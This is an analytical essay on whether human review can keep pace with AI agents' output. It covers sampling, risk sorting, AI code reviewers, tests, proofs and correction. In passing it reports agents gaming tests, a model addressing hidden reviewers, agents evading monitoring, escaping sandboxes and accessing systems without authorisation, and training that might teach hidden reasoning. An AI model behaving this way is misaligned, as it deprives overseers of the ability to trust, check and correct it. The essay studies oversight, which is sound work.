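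Their model allowed the risk of death to change direction at one level of occupancy, which they estimated from the data. The best estimate was 92.5% (95% confidence interval 88.9% to 96.0%). Deaths rose steeply with occupancy above that level, but occupancy had no statistically significant effect on deaths below it.

Occupancy above the threshold caused an estimated 78 of the 4,247 deaths in the sample, or fewer than one in fifty. But only 17% of patients experienced a day that crowded, and among them it caused an estimated 78 of 541 deaths, about one in seven.

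According to Kuntz and colleagues, the threshold exists because a hospital can absorb extra work only up to a point. It has some spare beds, managers can ask for overtime or postpone planned operations, and doctors and nurses work harder and put the sickest patients first. These measures protect patients until the hospital has no spare capacity left. After that, staff start to cut corners even with seriously ill patients, and stress makes them more likely to make mistakes.

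This account is plausible and resembles what may happen to overloaded reviewers, but the study linked occupancy to deaths without daily staffing figures or any record of what staff did differently on crowded days. It was also observational, so crowded days could have been more dangerous for other reasons. For example, doctors may send healthier patients home early when beds are short, leaving sicker patients on the ward. Kuntz and colleagues corrected for this in two different ways and found nearly the same threshold. They also controlled for the season, the day of the week and the patients' other illnesses. Curves with several bends did not fit significantly better.

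A review team shouldn't adopt 92.5% as its own limit. The researchers had no reliable bed counts for individual departments, so they treated each department's busiest night as 100%. Their occupancy figure therefore isn't the same as utilisation in the queue formula. A ward also has different ways of absorbing extra work than a review team does.

The shape of the relationship between load and harm is more useful than the number, because it determines whether moving work from a busy team to a quieter one helps. With a threshold, the quieter team can take on the work without missing more errors, as long as it stays below its own limit. If harm rose in a straight line with load, the move would achieve nothing, because the quieter team would miss as many extra errors as the busy team avoided. Kuntz and colleagues estimated that pooling beds among nearby hospitals would have prevented about a third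 of the deaths due to crowding.

A threshold is also a reason to add capacity only when it is needed. Just 4% of the department-days in the study were above the threshold. Adding 1% more beds everywhere would have saved about 21 lives in the sample, and staffing those beds only on the crowded days would have cost about 43% less than staffing them all the time. A software company with a similar threshold might gain more from engineers who can help with review on the busiest days than from one more full-time reviewer.

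Averages would hide this kind of problem, whether in a hospital's occupancy or a company's monthly review ratio. Mean occupancy was only 79%, but the harm came from a small number of very full days.

### Does AI review have a threshold?

No AI review data seem to show a threshold yet. To find one, researchers would need to know what share of errors reviewers catch at several levels of load. He and colleagues have detailed records of load at one company but don't know how many errors the reviewers missed. In Anthropic's study, testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but the published figures don't show whether the decline was gradual or sudden. Turan leaves measuring the curve in real reviewers to future work and believes even a small study would be the first of its kind for agents' actions.

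How a company should limit reviewers' work depends on how their accuracy changes as the load grows. If reviewers catch nearly everything up to some load and then get much worse, the company should set a firm cap a little below that point and needn't worry about small changes in load well under the cap. If they get slightly worse with every additional item, no load is completely safe, and the company has to decide how many missed errors it will accept in return for more output.

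Such a study would be much easier than the one on hospitals. Deaths caused by crowding are rare, and Kuntz and colleagues calculated that detecting a rise in mortality from 5% to 5.5% could take more than 85,000 patients. Researchers can plant as many errors as they like. About 100 at each load would usually be enough to distinguish a catch rate of 60% from one of 40%, though locating a threshold would take several load levels and probably more errors at each. The researchers would also have to assign the loads at random, because busy weeks may bring different kinds of work. They would need to record the time spent on each item to see whether reviewers were missing errors because they had sped up or because they were tired.

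## What can replace human review hours, and what can it not?

A company whose reviewers have reached their limit can hire more of them, produce less, or let something else do part of the checking. StrongDM, a software company, has taken the last option furthest by forbidding human code review. Security guidance from OWASP and a recent vote in the Debian project favor human review, although Debian requires less than one might expect.

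### The dispute over ending human code review

StrongDM's AI team does not let people write or review code. McCarthy (2026), the company's chief technology officer, explains why in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*. Before late 2024, he writes, errors piled up whenever agents worked on a long task, until the product collapsed. With a new version of Claude, correct work began to build up instead.

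His team checks what the software does and ignores how the code looks. It writes scenarios, each describing a user's task from start to finish, and runs the software through them against replicas of services such as Slack and Jira. The replicas let the team do thousands of runs an hour and test failures that would be dangerous to provoke in the real services. StrongDM says people still specify what they want and correct the system as a whole. McCarthy gives no figures for defects or incidents, so his account is evidence that a team can work this way, but not that the software is as reliable as reviewed code.

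OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes advice on software security, takes the opposite view. Its *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* tells developers not to deploy AI-written code unless a human has reviewed and approved it, and not to accept an AI's approval as a substitute. One reason is that an AI tool can't take responsibility for a security hole. Another is that if the same agent wrote the code and the tests, a passing result proves little. OWASP can't enforce this advice.

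In August 2026 the developers of Debian, a widely used operating system produced by volunteers, chose among eight proposals on AI. The winning text, in Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. It expects contributors to understand, review and test what the tools produce for their own submissions, but doesn't add a second person to check them.

Voters preferred this text to an outright ban by 287 to 115. Supporters of the ban had argued that reviewing newcomers' AI output burns volunteers out, and that newcomers who depend on AI never learn enough to replace those volunteers. Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* points out that Debian now relies on human review to address AI risk, although review is one of the first steps to shrink when volume rises.

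McCarthy's argument is about reliability, which a company could test by comparing defects in reviewed and unreviewed code. OWASP's argument is also about who is responsible for the result, a question that good defect figures wouldn't settle. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that StrongDM's approach upends the way people assign responsibility for software, and that regulators aren't ready for it.

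Few companies seem to have followed StrongDM. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe (Kerner, 2026, *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...*). CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. But 58% said they understand the intent of such code without understanding every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests.

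Public projects may even have become stricter. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over half in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human-written ones. Amplifying's small samples from later in 2026 gave much higher figures. The sources may disagree partly about who counts as a reviewer. The developer who invoked the agent was the only person to examine 40.1% of agents' pull requests, and the comparable figure for human-written ones was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less otherwise. That developer's check would satisfy Debian's rule, but not a company that wants a second person to review the code.

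### Checking a random sample

Reviewers can find out whether faults are common without reading most of the output. If a share f of all outputs is faulty, n random checks find at least one fault with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, the same formula as for comprehension audits. Setting that to 95% and solving for n gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − f)

| Share of outputs that are faulty | Random checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Time at 15 minutes per check |
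|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 75 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 749 hours |
| One in a million | about 3 million | about 749,000 hours |

The formula doesn't include the total number of outputs. Suppose a company's agents go from 10,000 outputs a month to 10 million. If 1% are faulty, 299 random checks a month are enough to notice at either volume. The review ratio would fall by 99.9%, but the company would be just as able to detect a common fault.

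Detecting a problem doesn't fix it, though. If 1% of 10 million outputs are faulty, there are 100,000 faults, and a sample of 299 will contain about three. The company still has to work out what went wrong and find the rest. That may be easy if one broken instruction caused them all, but if the faults have nothing in common, the sample only gives the company an estimate of how many there are.

At higher volumes, a fault also does more damage before random checks find it. A team that checks ten random items a day will take about ten days, on average, to come across a fault that affects 1% of outputs. By then, about 100 faulty outputs will have gone out if the system produces 1,000 a day, or about 10,000 if it produces 100,000 a day.

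The figures in the table assume that reviewers recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only 40%, a 1% fault rate is effectively 0.4%, and the team needs 748 checks instead of 299. Even if they recognise every fault, after 299 checks with no faults the team can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1%, so 10 million outputs could still contain nearly 100,000 faults.

Random sampling is close to useless for catching rare disasters. If one action in a million would be disastrous, 3,000 random checks have a 0.3% chance of including one. Reviewers who check actions after they run may also find the disaster only once it has happened.

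### Sorting by risk

To catch rare disasters, reviewers have to look where disasters are most likely. Most advice on AI agents now takes this approach. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, for example, wants organisations to require human approval at significant checkpoints. It lists high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user as triggers. Microsoft has told US standards officials that people should review only higher-impact or uncertain actions.

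Suppose agents take a million actions in a month, 100 of which would be disastrous, and people can review 10,000. If they choose at random, they can expect to see one of the 100. If a sorting system picks the 10,000 and includes 90 of the disastrous ones, reviewers see 90 times as many in the same hours.

The other ten run without any human check, so better reviewers wouldn't stop them. If s is the share of dangerous actions the system sends to people and d is the share of those that people stop, the share stopped overall is s × d. With s at 90% and d at 60%, nearly half of the dangerous actions still happen. More than 99% of the actions reviewers see are harmless, and people tend to miss such rare targets.

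Mislabelling a harmless action as dangerous wastes a few minutes of review, but mislabelling a dangerous action as harmless may lead to the loss of a database. This is a reason to flag too much, up to the point where the extra flags overload the reviewers. Randomly checking actions labelled low-risk helps to catch labelling mistakes only if they are common. In the invented example, checking 3,000 of the 990,000 unreviewed actions at random would have about a 3% chance of finding one of the ten dangerous actions among them.

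So a great deal depends on who assigns the labels. There are several possibilities:

- **People, through fixed rules.** Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that changes to payment logic, authorisation rules, database structures or shared interfaces should go to an engineer who owns that area, whoever or whatever wrote them. Rules like these are blunt, but a persuasive description can't get around them.
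- **The author.** Most low-risk changes at CodeRabbit ship with no human review, according to Gill. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces. Engineers who ship risky changes without asking for a review lose that freedom until their record improves. This gives them a reason to be honest, but the penalty comes after the bad change has shipped.
- **The agent.** An agent that has misunderstood what a command does will probably also misjudge how dangerous it is, so its own label is weakest when it matters most.
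- **A separate model.** Meta's RADAR combines one with fixed rules, and the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode does a similar job for single actions.

In LeadDev's survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need a closer look, and only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far the effects of a change could spread. According to OWASP, agents also routinely edit files nobody asked them to touch, such as build settings and unrelated tests, and reviewers who focus on the requested change overlook these edits. A label based on the pull request's description would miss them too, so labels should be based on which files changed.

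### AI reviewers

AI review is already common. In LeadDev's survey, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote. The survey also found that 82% reported manual review of most or all AI code, so many of these organisations must do both.

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) is the best recent test of AI as a gatekeeper. It tested three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models on 90 patches that agents had written to fix issues in Django, a framework for building websites. Every patch had passed a well-known benchmark's tests, but stricter tests, followed by a recheck of each label, showed that 55 were wrong and 35 correct. The models could run the code and write their own tests but had no internet access. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort, a setting that controls how much work it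 does before answering.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% |

More effort helped, although for Sonnet the difference could be due to chance. Even at the best setting, nearly half of the wrong patches got through. False alarms were much rarer. Of the 810 reviews, 315 were of correct patches, and the models rejected the patch in 27 of those, or about 9%.

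These error rates give a rough idea of what an AI gate would do in practice. Shen and colleagues count about one in six Django patches that pass the ordinary tests as wrong, or 167 in 1,000. At the average rates across all settings, the AI reviewer would stop about 69 of those 167 and let 98 through, and would also reject about 71 correct patches. The share of wrong patches among those accepted would fall from 17% to 11%. That improvement is worth having at an average of nine cents a review for Opus and less than half a cent for Haiku, but about half of the rejections would be mistaken, and someone would have to sort them out.

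The test was hard because earlier tests had already removed the easy faults. It had no human reviewers for comparison, and they might have done worse. Of the 55 patches labelled wrong, 32 may have failed a test for behaviour that the original issue didn't require, and without those patches the clear benefit of high effort disappears. Shen works for Trust My Bot, which makes a tool that reviews every code submission with AI, so the company had little to gain from such a lukewarm result.

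A second benchmark, from *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), tests whether AI reviewers can find the known bug that each of 174 real pull requests introduced. The best systems found about a third of the bugs. Gemini Code Assist, a commercial product from Google, found only 8.1%, although 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judged the product by its comments would have rated it highly despite the bugs it missed. Pereira and colleagues conclude that AI should assist human reviewers and shouldn't decide what gets merged.

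The bugs counted in the one-third figure had all got into the projects' code, so any human reviewers had missed them or let them pass. An AI that finds a third of them would add real protection on top of human review, but it might find a larger or smaller share of the bugs people do catch, which could be easier or simply different. The two best systems found nearly half of the serious bugs. The models tested, such as GPT-5.2, were no longer the strongest by the time the study appeared.

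Other work found more false alarms than Shen and colleagues did. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models often judge that correct code fails its requirements. The difference may be because Shen and colleagues let their reviewers run the code and told them to reject it only for an unmet requirement or a defect that matters. In LeadDev's survey, 74% said a human always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. Checking the flags catches false alarms, but it takes time and can't reveal what the tool missed.

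### When the writer and the checker share blind spots

Several weak AI reviewers will catch more wrong patches than one only if they make different mistakes. If two reviewers each accept 45% of wrong patches and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept about 20% of them. If they make exactly the same mistakes, both will accept 45%.

Real models fall somewhere in between. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 samples of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. When the same model did both reviews, 52% of the errors found by at least one review were found by both, compared with between 37% and 46% when different models did them.

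Two reviews by GPT-5.4 alone were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. A small, cheap model from another company did no better than the original model checking its own work. Song is the only author, and the records of the same-model reviews contain no raw model output, so the exact numbers should be treated with caution. Song also cites an analysis of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues (2025), which found that larger and more accurate models make more similar mistakes. If that continues, switching to another developer's model will help less over time.

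Some evidence suggests that models also judge their own work too leniently. In *Coding Triangle* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 was more likely to judge its own solutions correct than those of another model. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a similar problem in a 2025 study, where AI-written tests mostly checked for the kinds of mistakes AI makes and neglected the more varied mistakes of human programmers. It also notes that none of the studies it reviewed had directly measured the errors shared by a model that writes code and a model that reviews that code with no other information.

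### Tests and formal proof

A test runs the software on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. If the test passes, the software works for that input. Tests are fast, so a company can run them on every change, however many there are. But they leave every other input unchecked. People had screened the benchmark tests that Shen and colleagues started from, yet stricter tests rejected 18.6% of more than 14,000 patches that had passed the original ones.

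Tests can reject correct patches as well as pass wrong ones. When Shen and colleagues rechecked their 90 labels, they found seven patches that had failed only because a test required a detail the issue never mentioned, such as the wording of a message. One test was broken. Three other patches had passed every test but were wrong for an input no test covered.

Agents also learn to pass tests without doing the job. McCarthy found that his agents would make a function return "true" every time, which passes a narrow test and achieves nothing. OWASP warns that agents delete failing tests or weaken them until they pass. It recommends that people review every test an agent changes and write tests for security-critical code by hand. StrongDM instead keeps many of its scenarios outside the codebase, where agents can't rewrite them unnoticed. However, an AI model judges whether the software satisfied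 the user in each scenario, so this check has the same blind spots as AI reviewers.

Formal proof goes further than testing because it covers every possible input. Someone writes a specification of what the program must do in a mathematical language, and a computer checks a proof that the program meets it. If the proof is valid, nobody has to read the code to know that it meets the specification, however long the code is and whoever or whatever wrote it. The guarantee depends on assumptions about everything outside the proof, such as the hardware.

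It also covers only what the specification states. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in ascending order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. An expert would spot this omission at once, but the specification for a payroll system has thousands of places where a similar one could occur.

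A specification can be complete and still wrong. Robodebt's central fault was the rule that spread a person's annual income evenly over the year. Proving that the software followed this rule would not have prevented any false debts. To find the fault, someone had to compare the rule with the law and with how people on benefits earn money.

An AI can draft the specification, but if it has misunderstood the request, the code and the proof may both reflect the misunderstanding. People therefore have to check that the specification describes what they wanted. This usually takes less reading than checking all the code, but it can be harder. For more than half of the patches that Shen and colleagues called wrong, it was debatable whether the issue had asked for the behaviour in question, even though these were public issues that researchers had already studied closely.

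### What each substitute leaves for people

Combining these methods helps when they miss different faults. The main exception is a misunderstood request, which can pass an AI review, AI-written tests and a proof. People also remain responsible, but they don't agree on which person is. LeadDev asked who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of the respondents, 48% named the person who requested the change and 14% named the person who approved it.

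| Substitute | Faults it catches | Faults it misses | Human work that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Common faults, at any volume | Rare disasters, and most individual faults | Checking the sample properly, finding the cause and tracing the other cases |
| Sorting by risk | Dangerous outputs that look dangerous | Dangerous outputs with a low-risk label | Writing the rules, reviewing what the system flags and auditing the low-risk pile |
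| AI reviewers | Up to about half of subtle coding errors in recent tests | Errors that the writing model and the checking model share | Settling false alarms, and planting errors to measure what the reviewer misses |
| Tests | Wrong results on the inputs tried | Wrong results on other inputs, and code written only to pass | Deciding what to test and guarding the tests against changes by agents |
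| Formal proof | Every departure from the specification, if the assumptions hold | Anything the specification leaves out or gets wrong | Checking that the specification and its assumptions match what people need |

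## Does a falling ratio mean that mistakes are becoming harder to correct?

The review ratio can fall because people have stopped checking, or because tests, monitors and sorting by risk have taken over part of the work. To judge whether the fall does any harm, it helps to break correction into steps. After an AI system makes a mistake, people have to:

1. notice that something is wrong
2. trace it to its cause
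3. decide to act
4. stop further damage
5. undo the damage already done

Anthropic went through all five in February 2026 while training a model called Mythos Preview with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff noticed that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even when the task didn't mention one. They traced the habit to training environments (practice tasks with automatic scoring) whose instructions did mention a reviewer. Anthropic then discarded three days of training, returned to a copy of the model saved before it learned the habit, and changed the environments.

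The ratio directly affects people's ability to notice mistakes and trace their causes. Someone who reads the output may spot a mistake, and someone who has read the surrounding work has a better idea of where it came from. But spending more hours on review doesn't guarantee either. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some of its automated monitors' warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

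Review hours affect the other steps only indirectly. Deciding to act takes authority and willingness. The Robodebt scheme, for example, ran for years after officials knew of its legal problem. Stopping a system takes a way to cut it off, and undoing the damage takes backups and a way to deliver the repair. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed a security flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's source code had contained a fix for the underlying fault since February, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), but no new version came out at the time, so anyone using the released version still had the flaw.

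### The case that oversight is eroding

Mitchell and colleagues' argument that AI use wears down reviewers' skills builds on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are when it fails. Automation research supports Mitchell and colleagues' premise that good oversight takes skill and attention, but the evidence that AI agents erode both is newer and more limited.

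Mitchell and colleagues add that the decline could reinforce itself. Developers use people's approvals to train and evaluate models. If tired users approve whatever comes with a fluent summary, training may favour fluent summaries over careful work, which would make the next check harder. They cite research in which people preferred and trusted models that flattered them. But they present the full loop only as a possibility, and nobody has demonstrated it in working agents.

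If they are right, mistakes could keep getting harder to correct even while the ratio rises. A company might double its review hours by having engineers do nothing but approve agents' work, and those engineers would gradually lose the skills they need to check it.

The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, describe the problem in terms of cost. Companies give a task to an agent when that is cheaper than paying a person, but people can check the result only if checking fits the budget. In their model, the cost of checking a task is:

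c = w × t / S

Here w is an expert's wage, t is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was right, and S is the expert's experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, and a bad investment only after years. Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can predict some outcomes without waiting for them. But if experts' wages rise faster than their experience, checking becomes more expensive.

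Catalini and colleagues define a "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that agents can do affordably minus the share that people can afford to check. They expect it to widen because computing keeps getting cheaper and human time doesn't. But the gap can be zero even when agents can do many tasks that nobody can afford to check, because the two shares may cover different tasks. If both shares are 60%, as many as 40% of all tasks could be ones that agents can do affordably but people can't afford to check. The model's separate term for the overlap between the two shares is more useful.

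In the model, experience also fades unless people keep practising. Junior staff used to gain experience through routine work, which companies now give to agents. At an invented rate of 10% a year, people who stopped practising completely would lose half their experience in about seven years.

Evidence supports some of this. Catalini and colleagues cite research by Brynjolfsson and others on falling demand for entry-level workers in occupations exposed to AI. An August 2026 update by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs was 19% below that of their peers. This suggests that fewer beginners are getting the practice, but it will take years to learn whether fewer people become experts as a result. The speed of the decline in the model depends on values nobody has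 measured.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply a similar worry to whole societies. They argue that economies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work. States that rely on oil revenue, for example, depend less on taxpayers and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI did most of the work, economies and governments everywhere would have less reason to serve people. Companies and countries that kept strict human oversight would lose to those that didn't, and the winners could use their power to weaken the remaining rules.

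The economy's current dependence on human work is well documented. Labour receives about 60% of US national income, a share that has hardly changed in a century. However, the claims that AI will replace most of that labour and that competition will defeat every attempt to keep people involved are forecasts. Kulveit and colleagues are also mainly concerned with the power to decide and to stop. In their scenario, people might see exactly what was going wrong but lack the power to change it, which a count of review hours would not detect.

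### Why a lower ratio might do no harm

Much of what AI systems produce is easy to reverse. The harm from a mistake is roughly the damage per day multiplied by the days until someone stops it, plus the cost of repair and any permanent damage. A company that notices faults quickly and can restore yesterday's version of its software in minutes loses little by reviewing less code before release. The stable revert rates at the company He and colleagues studied are consistent with this, though they can't rule out damage that appears more slowly. This reasoning doesn't apply to leaked data or a payment to a thief, because no later correction brings these back.

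Better tools may also help people catch more mistakes per hour of review. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and alert staff to serious cases. The system covers more than any human team could, and OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

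Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better tools will help. But a clear explanation helps only a reader who still has the skill and attention to judge it, and it can make people trust a wrong answer more. No screen design prevents fatigue during a long session. Monitoring can also have gaps. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported in October that agents could have used a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

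People may adapt to AI agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These are good reasons to expect people to adapt slowly, but they don't show that people won't adapt.

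A company can also raise its review ratio by producing less. In 2026 the two leading AI developers showed that they could stop some of their work at short notice.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

| Announced | What stopped | What prompted it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 18 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that a coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking | Two weeks |
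| Anthropic, August 31 | Higher-risk reinforcement learning, and outside tests of unreleased models' hacking skills | Models' unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests | Several weeks for the training; some environments still paused on August 31 |
| OpenAI, September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | A research model's use of a configuration error to reach the internet | 11 days, until October 1 |

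The August pauses were partial. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), but kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, until August 28 according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic was the second leading lab to reveal a pause, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). It wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the isolated environments in which models run.

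During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its restricted environments to find faults it didn't know about. The agents found new software flaws, escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses before it resumed training. It also said it had found no way for agents to easily reach the internet undetected.

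These pauses are evidence against the strongest version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which competition makes slowing down impossible. OpenAI admits that tightening its research security brought "great cost and delays", but it went ahead anyway. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI, and these pauses were interruptions. But the pauses lasted weeks, and both companies slowed down in the same summer, so neither found out how far a long pause would set it back against a rival that kept going.

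Future pauses depend largely on the companies' own judgment. Anthropic once committed to pausing if a model's abilities outgrew the company's control, but it withdrew that commitment in February, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic now says the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to pace itself.

The summer pauses also don't show that developers slow down when their reviewers fall behind. Each pause followed an incident, so somebody had already noticed a serious mistake, though OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face. If a company's reviewers are missing mistakes, it may have no incident to react to.

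A less publicised freeze at Anthropic in April is more relevant. The company was creating training environments faster than it could vet them, and people had to decide on each one that its monitors flagged. It had also discovered that some training runs had accidentally rewarded or penalised a model's written reasoning, which might teach a model to hide its real thinking. Staff traced the mistake to several configuration errors, and also found other problems caused by a build-up of messy code.

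Anthropic stopped all changes to these environments for about a month. It rebuilt the review process, flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and required each repaired one to pass a new check. This is a clear case of a developer cutting output because checking couldn't keep up. Even so, Anthropic suspects that flaws it failed to remove contributed to the incidents it disclosed in July. In a September follow-up, it acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not led it to expect misbehaviour that severe.

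### Can a company restore the review it has lost?

A company can restore review hours within weeks if it is willing to take them from other work. Starting in April, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. Most had done so by early summer.

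Restoring people's understanding of the code takes longer. By the earlier rough estimate for code review, each developer's monthly output now takes 63 hours to read, and reviewers spend at most about 43. That leaves 20 hours of reading undone every month, or 240 after a year. If output then fell back to its old level, which takes 26 hours to read, reviewers would have 17 hours a month to spare and would need about 14 months to catch up. Catching up might take less time, because developers will have replaced or deleted some of the unread code by then. They could also ask an agent to explain the code, but they would need some way to check the explanation.

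Meanwhile, new work comes to depend on the old. A team can remove a faulty change made yesterday without touching anything else, but after six months dozens of other changes may rely on it, including some that work only because of the fault. Later stages of model training also build on earlier ones. Anthropic lost only three days on Mythos Preview because it caught the problem early. With an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, it did not detect a tendency to cheat on tasks until late in training, when going back would have meant discarding far more work.

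Expertise may be the slowest to return. In Catalini and colleagues' model, it returns at the same rate it fades. At 10% a year, people who resumed full practice would need about seven years to regain half of what they had lost, though real people may relearn a skill much faster than they first learned it. To prevent the loss, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI.

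None of this makes the loss permanent. A company that still controls its own systems can stop, read and rebuild, as Anthropic did in April, though this is harder the more it has built on unread work by then. Kulveit and colleagues argue that society could lose its influence irreversibly, but for a different reason, which is that people would no longer have the power to insist on a change.

### Two firms with the same ratio

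Two hypothetical firms each have 500 hours a week for review. Agents have raised the number of changes at each firm from 1,000 to 4,000 a week, so review time per change has fallen from 30 minutes to 7.5. Each firm plants the same fault in a copy of its billing system. The copy processes real orders but sends no bills. Reviewers at both firms approve the fault, which produces 1,000 wrong bills a day.

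| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | 6 hours | Still unnoticed after 30 days, when the testers reveal it |
| Time to trace | 3 hours | 5 days |
| Time to decide and stop | 1 hour | 3 days |
| Time to undo | 8 hours | 7 days |
| Total | 18 hours | 45 days |
| Wrong bills before the fault is stopped | about 400 | 38,000 |

Firm A has a separate program that recalculates a sample of bills and raises an alarm when the results differ. The firm also records which agent made each change, lets the engineer on duty switch a change off without approval, and keeps the previous version ready. Firm B relies on its reviewers and a monthly check of the accounts, both of which miss the fault. A manager has to approve any shutdown, and by the time one does, later changes depend on the faulty one.

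The ratio fell by three quarters at both firms, but only Firm B has trouble correcting this mistake. That doesn't prove the fall was harmless at Firm A. Its alarm may detect only billing errors, and its engineers traced the fault quickly partly because they still know the system. To find out, Firm A could repeat the test every few months with different faults. If the faults took longer to notice and trace each time as the ratio fell, that would be evidence that mistakes were becoming harder to correct. The evidence would be stronger if Firm A also tested a team whose ratio had stayed the same, for comparison.

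### What to measure alongside the ratio

The comparison suggests four measures, and all of them need some care.

**Catch rate** is the share of planted errors that reviewers find. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. Between tests, a company can watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the work is more complex. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of checking better.

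**Time to detection** should be measured from when the mistake happens. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system surfaces suspicious activity. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. These targets are useful for a fast response, but they exclude the time before the monitor detects anything. An average detection time can also mislead, because it leaves out mistakes that are never found. If a company plants ten faults, finds five within a day and never finds the others, the average is under a day. The share found within a fixed time, here 50% within a day, also accounts for the faults it missed.

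**Time to undo** should include all the time until affected people have the repair, which in Brotli's case meant a new release. A company can measure it by practising removing changes of different ages. Removing a change from last week might take an hour, while removing one from last year might take a month. If the time needed to remove year-old changes increased, that would show that the company was building on work it could no longer easily undo.

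The **share of irreversible actions** depends on how quickly people notice mistakes. If a company keeps backups for 30 days, it can recover a file that an agent deleted by mistake only if someone notices in that time. If the company typically takes 45 days to notice, the file will usually be lost. The company should count an action as irreversible if it probably couldn't undo it by the time anyone noticed. It should also weight these actions by the harm they could do, because a million sent emails may matter less than one deleted medical archive.

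These measures suit a company that can run tests on itself. For a whole economy, Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. Both would show how much control people had handed over. It is harder to measure whether people could take that control back, because nobody can run a drill across a whole economy.
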